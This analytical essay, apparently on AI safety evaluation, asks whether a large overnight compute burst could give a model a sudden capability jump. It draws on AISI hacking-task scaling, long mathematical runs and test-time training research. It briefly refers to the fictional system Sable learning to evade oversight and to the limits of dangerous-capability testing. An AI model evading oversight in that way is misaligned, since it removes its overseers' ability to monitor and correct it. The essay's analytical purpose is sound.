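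He expects that, up to some task length, giving a model twice the compute lets it handle a task twice as long. Beyond that length, returns get worse. For work that is easy to check, he guesses that doubling the task length might then take eight times as much compute. At that rate, a thousandfold burst would allow tasks only ten times as long, compared with a thousand times as long at the initial rate.

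AISI's results on hacking tasks fall between those rates. A budget of 2.5 million tokens for a two-hour task is 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work, and 50 million tokens for a 14-hour task is about 3.6 million per hour. So when the budget grew twentyfold, the tasks became seven times longer and the number of tokens per hour of human work roughly tripled. If, for illustration, 50 million tokens cost $60 and an expert costs $100 an hour, the AI's cost rises from 1.5% of the human cost to a little over 4%, which is still very cheap.

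AISI's other evidence on this point is harder to interpret. AISI gives an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 for the relationship between human time and the tokens a task needs, and says the two grow in proportion. But it also says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. An hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so on most readings the tokens grow much faster than the time. The examples fit the exponent better if it describes how human time grows with tokens. In that case, longer tasks need more tokens per hour of human work, and only part of the measured gain counts as what Greenblatt calls larger tasks.

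Greenblatt's account also has weaknesses. He says he drew his charts with invented data, and he only suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks. A commenter suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than their time horizon. If it does, spending per hour of human work is rising.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If hacking tasks behave like software tasks, the rise from two hours to 14 in AISI's results is a substantial improvement.

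Greenblatt's distinction matters less for planning a burst than for selling a service. A company that wants to replace workers needs its AI to stay cheaper than they are on every task, while a developer with one important problem can pay far more than a human would cost and mainly needs to know where the returns start to fall. The distinction still helps to interpret a rising curve. As long as the cost per hour of human work stays constant, the curve supports the weak claim about bursts but gives little support to the middle claim.

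### Longer thinking or better training

Toby Ord, by contrast, concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that longer thinking gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. He drew on the first generation of reasoning models, comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from 3.6. When both used about the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better on a set of competition mathematics problems. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens.

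Ord also compared how much each kind of compute improves scores. On several benchmarks, using 100 times as many tokens raised scores from about 20% to 80%. To get the same gain from reinforcement learning, OpenAI had to increase training compute about 10,000-fold. Ord warns that some models level off below 80% and that scores on other benchmarks improve more slowly with compute. His training figures come from OpenAI's own charts because other companies keep such data secret.

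How Ord divides the credit between the training and the extra tokens depends on which he counts first. He adds the training first, at the old chain-of-thought length, and then the extra tokens. If he had first given the old model 30 times as many tokens, it would probably have gained little, because it hadn't learned to use them, and the training would then have received most of the credit. Ord says that the training unlocked the ability to use longer chains of thought. Because the two improvements worked together, no single division of the credit is correct.

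Ord expects further progress to need ever more tokens, which would make AI steadily more expensive to use, but Greenblatt thinks newer models mostly do larger tasks at about the same share of human cost. Ord's own data give Greenblatt some support, since o3 needed only about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. AISI's results with a fixed token budget also support him. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget can't explain its lead over earlier models.

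Ord's factor of 30 is mostly a gain that models have already made. Reasoning models now think at length in ordinary use, so their normal performance already includes the easiest improvements from longer thinking. A burst of compute would have to add further gains, which are harder to get.

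## Budgets far larger than any used in training

An overnight burst on the largest site would produce 2.9 trillion tokens, and no developer can train a model on tasks of that size. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a great many tasks, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Training a model with a trillion active weights from scratch would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same compute would cover only about 20 attempts of 2.9 trillion tokens each. At 10 billion tokens per attempt, it would cover 6,000, which is still very few. In a burst, a model therefore works at a scale where it has had almost no practice, and the argument for a sudden jump depends on the model continuing to improve at that scale.

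### Compute extrapolation

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) calls this kind of continued improvement "compute extrapolation". His example is a model that never used more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a task during reinforcement learning. Without compute extrapolation, the model does better with 100,000 tokens than with 10,000, but gains nothing more from a million or a billion. With compute extrapolation, it keeps improving at a million and a billion tokens.

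Tillman sets the limit, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use at most N each. Using the largest task in training as the limit would give too much weight to rare exceptions, since a model learns little from a single huge task. Suppose ten million tasks use 10^17 FLOP each and one task uses 10^21. The big task takes only 0.1% of the compute, so N stays at 10^17, and a later run of 10^21 FLOP still counts as 10,000 times the training limit.

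He describes a model's extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier curve predicts. If a model scores 40% at N and the earlier curve predicts 60% at ten times N, an actual score of 50% gives a slope of 0.5.

If N is ten million tokens, an overnight burst on the largest site needs a ceiling of at least 290,000 to be fully useful. Tillman believes that in many cases there will be no absolute ceiling, or one between 1,000 and a million. The burst would be fully useful at the top of that range, but with a ceiling of 1,000, the model would stop improving after 10 billion tokens and more than 99% of the burst would be wasted.

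Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 did not extrapolate to budgets larger than those used in training. He thinks developers have begun to master such extrapolation only in the past twelve months, and perhaps only in some fields. The timing fits AISI's finding that hacking agents used to stop improving early as their budgets grew, but have made good use of much larger budgets since November 2025.

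But AISI's curves can't show whether the newer models extrapolate, because outsiders don't know N. The curves would look the same if developers had just started training on longer tasks. This matters for a burst because a model that improves only up to its training budget would level off soon after the point where AISI stopped. Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend, which also fits either explanation. Tillman accepts that people outside the companies mostly can't tell the two apart.

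He expects higher ceilings in fields where a system can easily detect small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking. As models learn to detect subtler progress, he expects extrapolation to spread to other work. He also expects better context management and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

### Keeping the work in familiar pieces

Context management means controlling which text a model is given at each step. When the text grows too long, the software can replace the earlier part with a summary or have the model save notes to files. A run of a billion tokens can then consist of 5,000 stretches of 200,000 tokens, each no longer than those the model was trained on. The whole run is far larger than any in training, but the text the model reads at any one time doesn't need to be unusual.

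When a model works in stretches linked by summaries, the weak point is the loss of information between them. If each summary has a 99.9% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 summaries. A permanent file solves that problem, but the model has to identify the fact as worth saving and, perhaps days later, look it up when it is needed. Better methods for either step would let the model make use of larger budgets, even if its reasoning didn't improve.

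Teams of agents split work across many texts at once, and there is fairly strong recent evidence that communication helps them. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared teams whose agents shared findings in a common directory with the same number of agents working separately. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles, a team matched the performance of four times as many separate agents, and its advantage grew with team size.

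A team of four agents also broke records on two optimisation problems. The first was to pack irregular shapes made of squares. The team scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four agents working separately and 0.894 for the previous record. The second was to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

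Park and colleagues' experiment bears directly on Sable's parallel scaling law because it varied whether the agents communicated while keeping their number fixed. They also report that a team could reliably solve a task that no single agent could. The middle claim about bursts requires this kind of result, but it takes a great many attempts to show that a single agent can't solve a task rather than solving it very rarely.

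Park and colleagues' comparison on ARC-AGI-3 goes up to 33 agents, and the best score was only 8% of the tasks. Getting from 33 agents to 200,000 would take more than twelve doublings. They also warn that separate agents may do better when compute is short or when there is no clear measure of progress. A burst relieves the shortage of compute but does not provide a clear measure of progress.

### The largest runs so far

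Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a test of very long programming tasks, with METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In the test, described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the copy has to give exactly the same output. In the first experiments, each attempt could use up to a billion tokens, except on the largest programs. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

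Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt version failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour, even two weeks of an engineer's time would cost $8,000, so the model cost about 3% as much or less. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, or less than $6 an hour, so it was long but used little compute per hour.

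The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. In *Import AI*, Clark (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on the larger budget. The models may also have seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI thinks memorisation doesn't account for most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised.

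Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem used more compute. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents took 11 days and wrote about six billion tokens.

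Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the people involved wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally told the agents what to work on first. The agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems, at an average of 200,000 tokens each. Although the whole run was enormous, a task of that size is ordinary, and Lean could check each result before other agents used it.

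The agents also knew the outline of the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, praised the result but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared map of all the statements and their dependencies. Any agent could see what still needed proving, and plain-language descriptions made theorems easier to find and reuse. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, describes the shared tree of statements as the key idea. Anthropic credits the later success to this change in how the agents organised their work, which supports Tillman's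 expectation about context management more than it supports the burst argument.

The largest run with a published token count was in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for the motion of fluids. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million.

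OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that it later connected with two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster described his and Alpöge's own progress, which built on a programme that other mathematicians had begun, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A burst of compute doesn't determine where to use it, and the rumour may have helped OpenAI decide.

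| Run | Time | Tokens written | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days | 6 billion | 6,300 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 88 hours | 130 billion | 410,000 |
| Overnight burst on the largest site | 16 hours | 2.9 trillion | 50 million |

The hypothetical burst would be only about 22 times larger in total than the Navier–Stokes run, but the run was much less concentrated. If OpenAI's model has a trillion active weights, about 8,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the largest site's capacity, could have produced the run's tokens. At 100 tokens per second, one agent could have written about 32 million tokens in 88 hours, so the run needed the equivalent of at least 4,000 agents writing continuously.

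In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis in one night. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it and a more general version. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians then confirmed the proof with several proof checkers.

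*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of his collaboration with Claude. Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then outpaced him and supplied dozens of steps that astonished him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed how much compute Claude used, so nobody outside the company can say whether this was a burst.

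Here too, an earlier attempt had failed. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove it but improved a related result. By November, new ideas had appeared, an expert was guiding the work, and the model may have changed as well, so a larger budget is only one possible reason for the different outcome.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, also shows what the system can do but not what the extra compute contributed. Measuring that contribution would require a token count and a failed attempt by the same model on less compute. Some impressive results need very little compute. OpenAI solved ten mathematical problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026) points out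 that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

To isolate the effect of the burst, someone would have to repeat the Navier–Stokes run with the same model, software and hints but far fewer tokens. AISI has made such comparisons on hacking tasks, with budgets of up to about 100 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used 1,300 times as many tokens and was reported without such a comparison.

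### Extending the curve to Sable

A rough calculation shows what the burst argument would predict if measured trends continued. On AISI's hacking tasks, 20 times as many tokens gave the best models a time horizon seven times as long. If the same relationship holds at every scale, the horizon grows as the number of tokens to the power log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65. Sable's 1.15 trillion vectors are 23,000 times AISI's largest budget in that comparison, 50 million tokens. Treating each vector as a token gives

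14 hours × 23,000^0.65 ≈ 9,500 hours.

That is nearly five working years, at 2,000 hours a year. A system with this horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a hacking project that would take an expert that long.

Small changes in the assumptions have very large effects on the answer:

| What happens beyond 50 million tokens | Time horizon at 1.15 trillion |
|---|---|
| AISI's slope holds, but gains stop at 1 billion tokens | about 100 hours |
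| Each doubling of task length takes eight times as many tokens | 400 hours |
| Start from the model that rose from 40 minutes to four hours, and keep its slope | 1,600 hours |
| AISI's slope for the best models holds | 9,500 hours |
| The horizon grows in proportion to tokens | 320,000 hours, or 160 working years |

The calculation draws a line through two points and extends it over a range more than a thousand times wider than the gap between them. It also treats all tokens alike, although AISI mostly measured what happens when an agent can keep working for longer, and Sable's extra compute comes from 200,000 chains running in parallel. If the chains communicate badly, the true figure could be closer to the top of the table than to the middle.

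It could also be higher, because newer models have gained more from extra compute on hacking tasks than older ones did, and a developer might improve the software around the model before attempting a large burst. The Navier–Stokes result gives a loose check. With 130 billion tokens, the same rule predicts a horizon of about 2,300 hours, a little over a working year, but mathematicians had worked on that problem for decades. However, OpenAI succeeded on a problem it had chosen, which is much weaker evidence than an 80% success rate on all problems of that length. The decades also include much work on failed approaches, so they overstate how long a mathematician with the right idea would have needed.

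The estimate of five working years is also uncertain because nobody knows how many tokens' worth of work one vector would do. It would rise to about 21 years if each vector did the work of ten tokens, and fall to about one year if ten vectors were needed to do the work of one token. The estimate is therefore best read as showing that measured slopes don't rule out a very large jump, and it gives little reason to expect one of that size.

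### Ceilings that nobody has measured

In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. Like AISI, he wants developers to report curves of performance against compute, and to account for large budgets in the frameworks they use to judge dangerous abilities. Longer reasoning, better software around the model and teams of agents keep raising what extra compute can achieve, so tests with small budgets increasingly understate what models can do.

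According to his slides for a Stanford course (2026), tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear or biological weapons typically cost less than $100 in compute, while a government could easily spend $10 million. That is 100,000 times as much, or nearly 17 doublings. Developers already spend such sums on a single problem, as in the Navier–Stokes run.

A tester can't close this gap just by spending more. Running each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks once with $10 million of compute would cost $710 million. Running each task ten times, to get some idea of reliability, would cost $7.1 billion. The developer would also probably have a new model before the tests were finished.

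Testing models on long runs also takes time. Palazzolo, in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, quotes Brown as expecting that models will soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely". To see how a model behaves after a month of continuous work, a tester may have to run it for a month. Outside testers often can't run even moderately large tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that before a model's release, researchers may share one connection to it and quickly reach its usage limits.

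Brown's argument shows that the ceiling is unknown, not that it is high. HealthBench levelled off within ordinary budgets, and some dangerous work, such as growing a pathogen, depends on experiments that more tokens can't replace. A rich attacker also needs a way to recognise success, and one who rents the model has to hide unusually heavy use from the company. But a safety test has to support the conclusion that a model lacks an ability, and it can't do that if performance is still rising when the money runs out. Tillman draws a similar conclusion and adds that developers are probably tracking compute extrapolation privately, since it affects who is ahead in the race to build better AI.

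### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

If testers can't afford to measure the full curve, they have to estimate the rest. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, and on a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. AISI still considers it an open question whether such forecasts are possible.

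The time a skilled person takes on a task is one guide to the token budget an agent needs. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the human time with the fewest tokens any tested agent had needed to succeed. Longer tasks needed more tokens, so a tester can use human time to estimate which tasks a given budget is too small for. But this method doesn't cover tasks that no agent has solved. Some may need only a larger budget, while others may be beyond present models at any budget, and a tester can't tell which from human time alone.

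Repeating short attempts has a similar limit. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, a tester can be fairly confident that its chance of success per attempt is below 3%, but can't tell how far below. A thousand attempts would almost certainly solve the task if the chance is one in 50, but a burst of 2.9 million would probably achieve nothing if it is one in a billion.

Measures of partial progress can help forecast performance at larger budgets. No model completed AISI's 20-hour network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a forecaster who counted only completed attacks would have seen no successes below that budget. The number of steps completed starts to rise at much smaller budgets, which gives the forecaster a trend to extrapolate. Partial progress on a proof is harder to score, because a promising line of argument can still lead to an obstacle that nobody can get past.

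A forecaster can also test a method on existing results, such as by predicting scores at 50 million tokens from runs of up to 5 million. This can rule out bad methods, though one that passes may still fail at a trillion tokens. Even forecasts made in the middle of a run can be far off. On the fifth morning of the Fermat project, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main steps in the proof, but they finished it that evening.

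## Learning during the run

When a model with fixed weights makes a thousand separate attempts at a problem, the last is no more likely to succeed than the first. Test-time training removes this limit by updating the weights while the model works. It trains the model on its own attempts, so each round can start from a slightly better model.

In each round, the model writes a batch of attempts. A verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model's weights in favour of the high-scoring ones. The changed model then writes the next batch. At the end, the software returns the best attempt from any round.

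The loop needs some early success to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a first batch of 512 has about a 0.05% chance of containing a solution. If every attempt gets the same failing score, the scores don't show which ones came closest. Researchers get around this by training on easier versions of the problem, or by choosing problems with a graded score, such as the running time of a program.

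The idea of learning for a single case is much older than language models. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) quotes the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "get the answer that you really need, but not a more general one". If a copy of a model is trained on just one problem, it can get worse at everything else without harming the result, because it doesn't have to answer other questions as an ordinary model does.

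### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion weights that reads the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how many remain. A tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The network's main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and used some 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical text.

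When search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof first generates variants of it to train on. Google's Gemini model writes variants guided by examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. These include simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. A program adds more by systematically altering the problem's assumptions and goal. The system discards anything that isn't valid Lean and has Gemini write further variants of the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem.

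A copy of the general network, which Hubert and colleagues call a specialist, then tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem. Every proof or disproof that Lean accepts becomes training data, so even a false variant can be useful. The system ignores failed attempts and stops once it has proved the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of this training on each. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini supplied hundreds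 of candidate answers.

Hubert and colleagues say that the training often solves problems that more search alone can't. Their benchmark results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because the training used far more compute than the search.

| Method | Compute per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam (university) problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
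| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Search gained 4.1 percentage points on the olympiad problems for each tenfold increase in compute between two TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours. Training for 500 TPU-days used 1,000 times as much compute as the 12 TPU-hour search, and gained 4.9 points per tenfold increase. If search had kept improving at its earlier rate, it would have solved about 56% of the problems with 500 TPU-days, only two points fewer than training did. Search might well have levelled off before that, but confirming that would require running a search with the same budget.

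AlphaProof's main training phase is better evidence that training can produce gains that more search can't. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

The benchmark runs were also closer to a second training run on a particular set of problems than to bursts on single problems. The system trained on many problems at once, with their variants in a common pool. At 500 TPU-days for each of the 258 olympiad problems, the total is 129,000 TPU-days, more than the network's whole main training phase used.

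One problem needs little compute compared with the bursts discussed earlier. If each TPU counts as one H100, the largest site could supply about 667,000 chip-days in sixteen hours, enough for 1,300 problems at 500 chip-days each. It is less clear whether the site could finish any one of them overnight, because each round of training can't start until the previous round has produced its weights.

General models have since overtaken the specialized AlphaProof. *Eureka* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no training specific to the task, proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, the collection that AlphaProof's university problems came from. The model wrote Lean code and revised it when the checker found errors. AlphaProof's training had given it early an ability that became common within about two years.

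### Learning to Discover at Test Time

A graded score lets a model train on the target problem itself, without easier variants. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) did this with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on problems in mathematics, programming and biology. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 attempts. Attempts average 16,000 tokens each, so a run uses about 410 million tokens and costs around $500.

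Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise a model's average score. That suits a model that will serve many users, but a researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent solution and doesn't care if the other 25,599 are bad. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt with score R a weight of

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting point).

Attempts with a weight above 1 become more likely and the rest become less likely, apart from a correction that keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The number β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. If nine attempts score 1 and one scores 2, the best attempt gets 23% of the total weight with β = 1 and 69% with β = 3. As β grows, the method increasingly optimises for the maximum score alone. A large β makes the early rounds unstable, but a small one makes the late rounds ineffective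 because the remaining improvements are tiny, so the software adjusts β during the run.

TTT-Discover also keeps its earlier solutions and usually starts new attempts from good ones. It scores each possible starting point by the best solution that has come from it so far, not the average, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

TTT-Discover set several records. It lowered the best known upper bound on the constant in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between members of the two sets occurs too often. TTT-Discover also wrote a GPU program for TriMul, an operation used in predicting protein structures, that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It would have won two past programming contests, one of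 them by only 65 points out of 567,000. It set no record on a second inequality, on packing circles into a square, or on another GPU program.

Some of the improvement didn't require learning. With the same number of attempts but no training during the run, the model reached 0.380906 on the overlap problem, which beat the previous record and accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

The clearest test of what the weight changes contributed used the TriMul problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched the two main parts of the method on and off, with 25,600 attempts each time:

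| Weights change during the run | Attempts build on earlier solutions | Best running time, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training the weights alone brought almost no improvement. Building on earlier solutions brought most of the gain, and training then made the best program another 1.7 times faster. Only the two together beat the human record. These figures come from one problem and apparently one run per setting, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. Still, this comes closer than the AlphaProof results to a fair test of the middle claim, because every version started from the same weights and made the same number of attempts.

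The method has two limits that matter for a burst. It works only on problems with a graded score, so it can't train directly on a theorem that a checker only accepts or rejects. Its rounds also run one after another. In a later measurement with a model of 8 billion weights, 50 rounds took about 12 hours, not counting the time to score the attempts.

### Keeping programs instead of changing weights

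AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, also improves during a run, but its language model stays the same. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares what follows to natural selection. The system takes some of the better programs from its store, uses the language model to change them, and scores the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the store, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The ranking also rewards variety, so that one early success doesn't crowd out all other programs.

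After many rounds, AlphaEvolve can produce programs that its language model would almost never write from scratch. What it has learned is in its store of programs, so deleting the store returns the system exactly to its original state. A developer can also give the stored programs to a different model, which isn't generally possible with changes to the weights.

The drawback is that the model can't get better at improving programs. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit by combining a store of this kind with test-time training. On a circle-packing task, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached an average score of 2.35 after 200 rounds with training, compared with 2.10 after 600 rounds without it. A model that was trained during the run but had to start every attempt from the original program did worse than one with a store and no such training, because it couldn't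 learn to make improvements that depend on earlier ones. This result agrees with the TriMul experiment.

Later work suggests that the weights may not need to change. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the search methods of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve but replaced the training with written notes. The model regularly summarised practical lessons, such as which mistakes make a program fail, and ideas that had raised the score, then used these notes in later attempts. This beat the published results of weight training on all five mathematical tasks. In the three cases where they measured compute, using notes took 83 to 85% less of it. Combining notes with training gave worse results than using notes alone.

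The differences in score are very small, though. On the overlap problem, the larger model reached 0.380862 with notes and 0.380876 with training. On one inequality, an 8-billion-weight model with neither notes nor training scored slightly better than the trained one. The comparison uses too few runs to establish that notes are generally better. But it shows that a model may not need weight changes to learn from its own attempts during a burst, at least when it can already understand and apply the lessons.

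Results in formal mathematics are a similar warning about elaborate methods. *h1* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a later agent that edits marked parts of Lean files. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the agent resolved nine of 353 formalised Erdős problems. But *Eureka* notes that a basic loop of writing a proof and checking it also solved all nine, though it used more compute on the hardest ones. The more elaborate method therefore solved no additional problems.

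A compromise is to train only a small adviser. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 or 14 billion weights to write suggested changes in ordinary language, while a much stronger model with fixed weights, GLM-5.2, wrote the code. On a problem of packing irregular shapes, this combination scored 91.89. A different search method using GLM-5.2 without a trained adviser scored 83.80, and the best human solution scored 89.10.

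The stronger model mattered as much as the adviser. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the code instead, the score was 83.19. Training gpt-oss-120b itself gave 83.72, so the small adviser achieved nearly the same result at about 58% lower cost. During a burst, a developer could therefore add some learning to its largest model without paying to retrain it.

### A temporary specialist

AlphaProof's specialist is the clearest real example of a system that was more capable during a run than after it. Once the specialist has proved its theorem, the developer can delete it and return to the general network, which may be unable to find the proof again within an ordinary search budget. Returning to the earlier model is even simpler with TTT-Discover, because training adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the earlier model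 exactly.

This supports the middle claim only in a broad sense, because the specialist's weights differ from those of the system it came from. But that difference hardly matters to a company observing the system from outside. If the system solves a problem one day and fails on a similar one the next, it was temporarily more capable, whatever happened to the weights.

How alarming such a system would be depends on how widely its new ability applies. *ThetaEvolve* tests this directly. Wang and colleagues took the small model they had trained on circle packing, froze its weights, and gave it other mathematical optimisation tasks. On average it did much better than the original model, and it often matched models trained on those tasks, but the best results improved only slightly.

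The model had evidently learned something about how to improve programs, not just where to put circles. In a control experiment, rewarding a model only for producing a proper change to the program, whether or not the change helped, brought no improvement. So the gain didn't come merely from learning the required format. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training on a single mathematics problem improved a model's results on other problems from the same collection.

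In both cases, the new problems closely resembled the old ones. Wang and colleagues' tasks all asked for a program that raises a number, used the same kind of store and had an automatic evaluator. The ability to improve such programs could be valuable in AI research, where engineers often want faster code. But it is much narrower than what Sable gains from its night of mathematics, when it also learns to deal with people and evade oversight.

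Narrow training can also damage other skills. *CFA* (2026) measured this in small models that work with images and text. After ordinary reinforcement learning on medical questions, one model answered 99.8% of questions in that field correctly, but its score on the worst-affected other benchmark fell by 67.4%. A training method designed to protect other skills reduced the loss to 0.3%. On a navigation task, the same method reduced the worst loss from 40.5% to 3.5%, and the model learned the task better than with any other method tested. Specialised training can therefore avoid most of this damage. But established protective methods were unreliable. One worked well on the medical questions for a small model, but a model twice the size had a 94.1% loss after training with it.

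These were lasting changes to a model for general use, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens in test-time training. TTT-Discover's adapter and its correction against drifting may limit the damage. A developer who plans to delete the specialized model can ignore the damage unless the problem requires one of the damaged skills.

Test-time training can make a model worse at the task it is working on. In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) applied several methods to a model with 7 billion weights. One method, in which the model learns from a supplied document, raised its share of correct answers about short passages from 4% to 47%, but lowered its score on mathematics from 53% to 16% and on programming from 25% to about 1%. They then trained the model to decide whether to learn, and by which method. Its overall score rose from 26% to 51% on a set of questions chosen so that most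 would benefit from some kind of training.

Their system stores each specialised adapter with a short description of what it is good for, and loads it again when a suitable question arrives. The base model never changes, but an ability that took a good deal of compute to acquire can then be used with an ordinary amount of compute. The skills don't all have to fit into one set of weights, though the system still has to identify which adapter suits a new problem.

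## What the system keeps when the burst ends

When the operator returns the chips to ordinary work, the text the system wrote during the burst remains, such as a proof, a program or a list of ideas that failed. The system may be able to look some of this text up later, and the developer may train the model on it. Lookup and training help the system in different ways once it is back on its ordinary budget.

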